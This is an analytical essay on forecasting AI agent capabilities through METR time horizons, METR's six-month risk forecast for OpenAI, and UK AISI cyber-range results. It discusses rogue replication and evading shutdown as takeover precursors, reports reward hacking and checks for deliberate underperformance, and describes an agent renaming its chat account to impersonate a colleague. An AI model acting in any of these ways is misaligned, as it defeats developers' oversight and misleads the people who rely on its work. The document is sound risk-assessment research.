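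It doesn't establish how strict, though. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven of 14 models better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better. The curves are nearly identical in the middle, where most of the data are, and diverge at the extremes. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's Weibull fits is a twentieth of the one from the logistic fits. This gap is wider than in the table above because curves fitted to all the data need not agree at 80%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He had expected Opus 4.5's large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons to go with a human-like $\kappa$, but in Hamilton's fit its value was similar to those of other AI models.

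If the hazard rate really falls during a task, agents may be recovering from their mistakes, or agents that understand a task well enough to get through its early steps may rarely go wrong later. A developer could then check closely at the start and less often afterwards. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original proposal.

Suppose half the tasks of any given length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 8 hours. The agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. With one constant hazard rate for the whole set, the two-hour figure would be 34%, the square of 58%. It is higher because most of the successes at two hours come from tasks with the longer half-life. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. The agent isn't getting safer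 as it works, so the developer would do better to separate the two kinds of task than to relax the checks.

METR's data contain strong signs of such a mixture. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same agent repeated the same task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A model that treats runs as independent and considers only task length predicts about 60%. An agent with an 80% success rate at some length is therefore more like one that nearly always completes four in five tasks of that length and nearly always fails the other. If a task recurs, a developer can use this by testing the agent on it several times before leaving it unattended. If the task is new, the developer doesn't know which kind it is.

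The clustering may be weaker elsewhere. *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), describes 500 benchmark runs on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over 18 months, reliability had improved only modestly, while accuracy had improved substantially. This weakens the case for any rule that lengthens the permitted task in proportion to the 50% horizon.

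Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual horizon curve is not enough to tell how the hazard rate changes within a task. Tasks that each have a constant hazard rate could produce any logistic curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less. Hamilton's results are therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task.

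Repeated runs can show whether the hazard rate is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the hazard rate falls as the agent works, the second hour of a run is less risky than a fresh start, so the single task would have to be longer than two hours to match the two short runs. If the rate rises, the matching task would be shorter than two hours.

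Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five most capable models tested on the original suite. On the enlarged suite, Zhao could run the same analysis for five leading models, and three of them showed a rise. A broader analysis that used only tasks METR had timed people on showed no rise for any of ten models. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas the factor should be 4 if hazard rates are constant.

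This is a preprint by one author, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. It relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the result holds, it may only mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a human, not that the agent deteriorates during a run. Distinguishing the two would require repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths. For now, developers have no good evidence that would justify checking less often late in a run.

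### Limits on actions instead of minutes

Every failure counts the same in all these curves, so even a well-measured 99% horizon would leave out most of what a developer needs to know about the 1% of attempts that fail.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company which shows that the length of a run can have little to do with the harm it does. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions. Only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A 30-minute limit would never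 have interrupted the run, and a check halfway through would have come after both changes. A rule requiring approval before any change to user accounts would have stopped the more serious one with a single interruption.

For a run with many possible errors, the expected harm is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that action $i$ goes wrong and $c_i$ is the cost if it does. Limiting the length of a run reduces the number of terms in the sum. It does nothing about a single large one, such as a payment or a deletion with no backup. A developer can deal with those by withholding the permission or requiring approval, and can let the agent run much longer where every change is easy to undo.

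Sorting actions this way is difficult. Someone could have changed the account name back, but nobody did. Nobody can reliably undo a chat message once a colleague has acted on it, but an agent that needed approval for every message would hardly be working alone. Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm, because in current systems the restored agent may repeat actions that already took effect, including payments.

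Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the problem was not irreversible damage but a faulty plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Undoing an agent's changes therefore limits the damage but often won't get the task done.

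The errors tended to start early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and become visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures support an early review by someone outside the run. They don't show that the hazard rate falls with time, since the study covered only failures and looked for the earliest error that led to each one. A single Claude instance annotated each run, so the percentages are provisional.

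METR's 98% standard applies to work where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check, so a developer would have to judge whether each kind of task meets both conditions before using a horizon. The horizon would also have to be measured on similar work, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its half-life on visual computer use would be three to seven minutes, and even Ord's original formula would allow tasks of only two and a half to six seconds at 99% success.

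A half-life is more useful where a developer can undo every change and check the result easily, for instance when an agent writes code on an isolated copy of a project. A failure then wastes computing time and some of a reviewer's attention, so a success rate of 50% or 80% may be good enough, and METR measures both. The developer can use these rates to estimate how much work will need redoing. Running the agent again will help less than the rates suggest, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

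## METR's six-month risk forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In 2025, METR made two forecasts for OpenAI that each covered everything the company would build over several months, whereas a limit based on a half-life applies to one task at a time.

METR made its first forecast in August, for GPT-5. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. METR counted development as incremental if it improved capability no more than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 did, and involved no changes to the models' architecture or access that mattered for risk. On METR's original task suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes, so another increase by the same ratio would bring the horizon to about 3.4 hours.

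METR soon saw that this definition was circular. An assurance that covers only small improvements can't be wrong about a large one, and the developer can't use it to decide when to test again. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR therefore set a fixed period of six months.

The November forecast covered two dangers that METR regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off an explosion in capability. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and evades shutdown. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop next. It did not assess misuse or whether the model was aligned. It also left out the risk that OpenAI's models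 would sabotage the company's own work, which it had covered for GPT-5, because it had struggled to decide what such an assessment should include.

### The starting point

METR put Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It then checked whether the model was on trend, since a result far above the trend line would have suggested that the old growth rate no longer applied. The estimate fell between the values predicted by 7-month and 4-month doubling times and was statistically compatible with both.

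That was a weak test because the interval was so wide. The increase from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, taken alone, implies a doubling time of about 14 months. METR had other reasons to think the improvement was modest, including OpenAI's results on other benchmarks. It also gave the model two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had.

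METR checked whether it might be underestimating the model. It reviewed 81 runs with visible reasoning and found no sign that Codex-Max was deliberately underperforming, though it called this evidence weak. It had counted 14 runs as failures because of reward hacking, and counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Some failures also seemed to result from problems with the tasks. Excluding seven problematic tasks gave a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes, and excluding them while also counting the reward-hacking runs as successes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes.

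METR judged that none of this affected its conclusions. That seems right for the model it had tested, because even five hours is far below the level that worried METR. It is less obviously right for a forecast, since any error in the starting point grows with the horizon.

### The worst case for April 2026

METR made the forecast with a hierarchical bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the existing one. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the procedure draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts. A draw with more tasks that suit AI systems gives higher time horizons.

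From each draw, METR estimated both Codex-Max's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. It then moved the starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally for some time before the release. For draw $i$, the projected horizon $t$ days after the release is

$$H_i(t) = H_{0,i} \cdot 2^{(t+60)/D_i}$$

where $H_{0,i}$ is the estimated horizon of Codex-Max and $D_i$ the estimated doubling time in days. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded. For April 2026, it was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

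A hand calculation shows how cautious this was. Mid-April was 147 days after the release, and adding the 60-day shift gives 207 days of growth. The table lists the resulting horizons for three doubling times and three starting points.

| Starting horizon of Codex-Max | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (November report) | 5.3 hours | 8.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
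| 3 h 57 min (enlarged suite, 2026) | 7.7 hours | 12.8 hours | 19.8 hours |
| 5 h 15 min (reward hacks counted, seven tasks removed) | 10.3 hours | 17.1 hours | 26.3 hours |

In January 2026, METR reported a central trend across all companies in which time horizons doubled every 89 days. Extending that trend from 2 hours 42 minutes gives almost exactly the worst case that METR had forecast for OpenAI two months earlier.

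Part of that change came from the enlarged task suite. On the original suite, which METR used for the forecast, the 109-day doubling time since 2024 gives a time horizon of only about 10 hours, so METR's worst case was still slightly above the fastest trend in the data it had used. METR had also fitted its trend to OpenAI's models alone, over a longer period.

The margin was wider for the 20-hour bound. The horizon would have had to double every 72 days to reach it by mid-April from the measured starting point. The lower rows of the table show how much of that margin depended on the starting point. Starting from the horizon that METR later measured for Codex-Max on the enlarged suite, an 89-day doubling time gives 19.8 hours.

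METR also described its forecast as covering six months, but mid-April was only about five months after the report. By 19 May, when the six months ended, an 89-day doubling time would have taken the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 17.6 hours. That is still below the bound, but much closer to it than METR's published figure of 13 hours 25 minutes.

### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

METR argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would be too weak to pose either danger. It expected the agent to fail at least half of the tasks that take a software engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the agent would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

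For the tenfold research speed-up, METR's argument depends on the time people spend checking. If reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes a fraction $r$ of the time needed to write it by hand, then

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{r}$$

METR thought that $r$ would stay above 10% in at least some areas, which would limit the speed-up there to less than tenfold. A larger speed-up would require agents so reliable that people hardly had to check their work. This argument holds for a company that keeps checking, but a company could stop too early and accept the errors.

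METR expected rogue replication to demand much more reliability than METR's own tasks do, because an agent would have to carry out complex operations while avoiding law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. METR also pointed out that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and experienced developers had gained little or nothing from AI tools in METR's early-2025 trial.

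These are good reasons to think that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would fall short, but they don't show at what horizon the danger begins. The same reasoning would apply about as well to 15 hours or 30. METR had never observed an agent with a horizon near 20 hours, and it had few tasks that long. Of the five example tasks it listed, two were hypothetical and it was still building the other three.

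A failure rate above 50% also protects against some harms better than others. An agent that has to keep itself running for months must succeed repeatedly, so frequent failure is a serious obstacle. If one success is enough to cause harm and nobody notices the failures, an agent with a 20% success rate has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. METR's threshold is therefore more convincing for replication than it would be for a one-off theft or act of sabotage.

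OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, puts the model below the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, which is compatible with METR's conclusion. OpenAI's judgment covers only the finished model, while METR's also covered its successors.

### What METR had to take on trust

Only OpenAI could see some of the ways the forecast could fail, so METR used a checklist of assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the checklist as new with the GPT-5 evaluation. METR published this summary of the answers for Codex-Max.

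| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fitted the increase in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
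| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight over its security-critical work |
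| The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable | OpenAI gave METR confidential information about them |

METR did not verify any of these statements. The last one matters most for the forecast, and it is the only one whose content METR could not publish. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything about the subject, and the information it then received made it more confident in the 20-hour bound. Outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but they can't check whether that information supports the bound.

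OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and that no conclusions changed because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The published statements describe OpenAI's practices in November 2025, but they do not commit the company to keeping those practices for six months or to telling METR about an unusually large training run. This is a serious gap because METR assumed in its forecast that there would be no algorithmic breakthrough or large increase in computing power, and said it could not rule out a trend break caused by either.

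The 97.5th percentile therefore overstates how safe the forecast was. Let $b$ be the probability of a trend break during the period, and $q$ the chance that such a break pushes the horizon past the worst case. The overall chance of passing it is then

$$P = bq + 0.025(1-b)$$

If there is a 10% chance of a break and half of such breaks go past 13 hours 25 minutes, $P$ is about 7%, nearly three times the 2.5% implied by the percentile. METR gave no figure for $b$. It had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little experience to base an estimate on. It hoped to work with developers on judging how likely breaks were and catching them early. Requiring developers to report large scale-ups and major algorithmic improvements as they happen would be an easy way to start.

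### OpenAI's models stayed below the forecast

The table shows METR's published horizons for OpenAI's models from the forecast period, all on the enlarged suite, with two of Anthropic's for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
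| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | likely at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

OpenAI's longest horizon was about half of METR's worst case and a third of its upper bound. Slow growth predicted these results best. From a starting point of 3 hours 57 minutes, a 7-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours by mid-April, while a 4-month doubling time gives 9.1 hours, well above any horizon METR measured for OpenAI. Both figures leave out the 60-day shift, which concerns unreleased models.

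Reliability improved less than METR had allowed for. METR had expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, but for the three newer OpenAI models it was between a sixth and an eighth. This makes the two dangers look even less likely, although METR's curve fitting tends to underestimate 80% horizons.

The figures are too noisy to show much about the pace of progress within the period. METR first published the figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex before its March correction, so they may be somewhat too high. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to distinguish even models that obviously differ in ability. The apparent decline from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is therefore no evidence that OpenAI stopped making progress.

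A bigger problem is that the forecast also covered models OpenAI had not released, for which METR has published no time horizons. When METR last updated its record in May, it had also not measured GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April.

The 60-day shift suggests a way to test the forecast on an internal model. A model that OpenAI released in late June should have had an equally capable internal equivalent in late April, though this is a guess. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. With cheating counted as failure, as METR had done for Codex-Max, the forecast held by only about two hours.

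METR had access to OpenAI's internal models during the forecast period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were willing to share. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. This is consistent with the November forecast, since rogue replication requires agents that can keep their resources and evade shutdown. It also shows that harmful behavior short of the threshold had become plausible within four months. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

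### Anthropic's models came closer to the bound

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, and the industry as a whole was already further ahead when METR made it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as Codex-Max, and METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, close to the 5.3 hours that a 7-month doubling time predicted for OpenAI the following April.

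Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon came within an hour and a half of the 13-hour worst case, but the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes the RE-Bench problems, which suit the model well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times would lower the estimate by 25% to 40%, with or without the public tasks, though METR considers its size very uncertain.

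METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is above the forecast's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. But METR made the forecast on the original suite and measured Mythos on the enlarged one, where horizons tend to be longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Codex-Max's horizon as 173 minutes on the original suite and 37% longer on the enlarged one. If the same ratio held at higher levels, the worst case would be about 18.4 hours on the enlarged suite. Mythos could be above or below that, because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

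The same adjustment doesn't work for the 20-hour bound, because METR justified the bound by the kinds of work that take a person 20 hours, and those tasks don't get longer when METR changes its test suite. A developer that uses a time horizon as a threshold therefore has to reconsider the threshold with each new version of the test, because a new version can raise an agent's measured horizon even if the agent is no more capable.

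### A bound beyond the range of the test

METR had evidence in November that its suite could not measure a 20-hour horizon well. It had calculated the horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks.

METR meant this as a lower limit on the longest horizon the suite could measure. The composite benefits from luck and hindsight, because it takes the best result on each task from all the agents METR had tested, and some of those results may include reward hacking. METR didn't think anyone could build an agent that performed nearly as well with one attempt per task. Even so, the composite fell short of 20 hours, so a real agent would have had to beat it to score 20 hours. Most of the tasks that mattered took people eight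 hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

METR concluded that the suite was not saturated, which was reasonable for a model with a horizon under three hours. But the suite also had to show when a later model was approaching the bound. Agents with horizons of 18 and 25 hours would probably both have solved nearly every task, and the measured difference between them would have depended on a handful of tasks. METR had this problem with Mythos Preview, even though it had by then more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer.

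A threshold that METR could have checked by measurement would have been closer to 10 hours. On METR's worst-case path, OpenAI would have reached that level in early March, about five weeks before mid-April. The forecast would then have supported an assurance of three or four months instead of six. METR's higher bound allowed a longer period, but nobody could have enforced that limit with the tests available.

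The 20-hour bound may still have been a conservative judgment about danger, at least for AI research. Anthropic had an agent with a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, but six months later the company doesn't seem to have been close to METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up. In October, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though this isn't directly comparable with the threshold because Anthropic was already using AI a year earlier.

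METR's six-month assurance for OpenAI ended on 19 May 2026. The November report attached no consequence to its expiry, so OpenAI could keep developing its models without a new forecast. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no report on another OpenAI model until GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, more than five weeks later. METR's industry-wide exercise had looked at OpenAI's models in February and March, and the next one began in August. METR now proposes to study how developers' agents behave internally, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developers' own progress.

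## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend and its revisions

OpenAI's public models stayed below METR's worst case, but fitted trends predicted progress in cybersecurity much less accurately over the same months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 to test advanced models, fitted one trend in November 2025 and a steeper one in February 2026. By the end of April, two new models were far above both trends.

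### Measuring cyber tasks at 80% reliability

AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a method close to METR's. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The post focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

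AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap keeps results comparable, but it understates what models can do, probably by more for recent ones. In AISI's larger network exercises, where models get up to 100 million tokens, recent models gain the most from extra tokens. If that also holds for the shorter tasks, the capped trend understates how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

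### From 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. Its February estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

Three months of progress can hardly explain the whole revision. If both lines started from the same point in September 2024, the first would have risen by 1.75 doublings by November 2025 and the second by 3.6 doublings by February 2026. The horizon would have had to grow more than threefold in those three months. Different models or starting dates probably account for part of the change, and AISI notes that its older estimates relied on even fewer models.

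AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model determined the slope, but this test can't establish whether the next models will follow it.

### Two models as a test of the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI had used neither model in its earlier fits, so they provide an out-of-sample test of the fitted curve. Anyone who plans with such a curve is using it as a prediction, although AISI says its curve is not one.

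The table shows how much growth each fit implied between its own date and mid-April. The last column extends Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the end of September 2025 to 7 April. It is only a rough guide, because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on either line.

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth to mid-April | Expected 80% horizon on 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 times in five months | 27 minutes |
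| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.3 times in two months | 40 minutes |
| February 2026, fastest variant | 4.1 months | 1.4 times in two months | 46 minutes |

The measured results were far higher than either fit implied. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Taken at face value, these results imply an 80% horizon of eight hours, which is 12 times the February fit's estimate and about 17 times the November fit's. It is also 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, which would mean a doubling time of about five or six weeks.

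Six tasks are too few to establish that figure. A model that reliably solves 80% of all tasks this long and always fails the rest would have a 26% chance of solving all six tasks chosen at random. A model that reliably solves only 61% would have a 5% chance. Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon could therefore be well below eight hours.

The six tasks are still strong evidence against the old trend. If success falls with task length as slowly as METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would solve about 48% of eight-hour tasks and have roughly a 1% chance of solving all six. Doubling the expected horizon to 80 minutes would raise that chance only to 4%. These figures assume that the six tasks are independent, and the evidence would be weaker if all six happened to suit AI systems.

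### Why AISI did not announce a new trend

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Because they came out 16 days apart, their results show a higher level of capability but give almost no information about the rate of improvement afterward. AISI also had few human completion times for its longest tasks, and no tasks long enough to show where the models' reliability would drop.

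Two companies reached this level at almost the same time, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI drew the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics cited GPT-5.5's comparable benchmark results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about Mythos. But two models with similar scores can both be far above the earlier trend.

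AISI was right not to fit a new slope to what was practically one new date. But a planner already had enough information to act, and it would have been a mistake to keep the old schedule until the new slope was known. If the horizon had jumped to 12 times the February line and then gone back to doubling every 4.7 months, every later threshold would arrive about 17 months earlier than planned. Even a threefold jump would bring each one forward by more than seven months.

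### The 32-step network exercise

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, a measure that doesn't depend on time horizons. Each range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

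The difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other range. So a limit a developer sets after testing one checkpoint may not suit the next, even when the model's name and release date stay the same.

Completion rates can also make steady progress look sudden. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks it completes, from 30% to 60%.

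This lends some support to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which argues that the latest models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. Its main example is a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved largely correct. But that benchmark measures software repairs, and an accurate forecast there doesn't make a cyber trend that missed by so much more reliable. AISI's own calculation from METR's software data also supports the Forum's argument, since including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

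Both ranges AISI used in April were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. They had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and began building harder tests.

### A second forecast fails in December

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. On the February trend, the cyber horizon would have doubled in that time, so a test set at the limit of what models could do when work began would have been out of date by the time it was ready. AISI tried to allow for progress and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

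AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two models had solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in.

An error in the setup makes the forecast's failure somewhat less clear-cut. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that both models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login credentials. The exercise they solved was therefore easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about.

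Other tests suggest a smaller step between the two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. The gains are large, but a developer looking only at Zero Energy would have seen an increase from zero to 100%.

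Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the best models, but time and cost still do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. In May, AISI said it was too early to identify a new trend. By December, it saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. This is a judgment about the direction of progress, and the December results can't supply a new doubling time because passing a range does not yield a time horizon.

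The February estimate was still in use at the end of November. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces the British prime minister's call for international guardrails to AISI's research, including the fall in the doubling time from eight months to under five. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence authority, told organisations to regard any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months, so annual reviews would be hard to defend on either trend.

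Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI changed its limits twice in 2026. In February, as a precaution, it treated a model as "High" for cyber capability for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, and restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group.

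Both decisions appear to have been based on assessments of the individual models, and there is no sign that either was based on a fitted trend. OpenAI may have used internal forecasts when it planned its safeguards, but each rating applied to a particular model and took effect when that model launched. The outside evidence is also about individual models. Irregular compared Astra with its predecessor, and Constantin reports that AISI regarded the Zero Energy results as support for the "Critical" rating.

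A trend would have been hard to use here. AISI's horizon is a length of time, while OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do in an attack, and nobody has established how many hours correspond to "Critical". OpenAI reached that level seven months after February. A planner in February who guessed that it required a horizon ten times longer would have predicted 27 months using the 8-month doubling time, or about 16 months using the 4.7-month one.

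A precautionary rating avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the doubling time. The developer adds safeguards when it can't rule out the capability. But the rating gives little warning, because OpenAI can test a model only once it exists, and by then the safeguards have to be nearly ready.

For Astra, OpenAI strengthened refusals and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone making five independent attempts would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch people who repeat them, but the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI would also restrict who gets the full capability.

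How long that restriction remains useful depends partly on other developers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't control access after release. In mid-2026, AISI found that one such model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap applied to Astra, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects them to reach that level in 2027, according to CursDeGuvernare.

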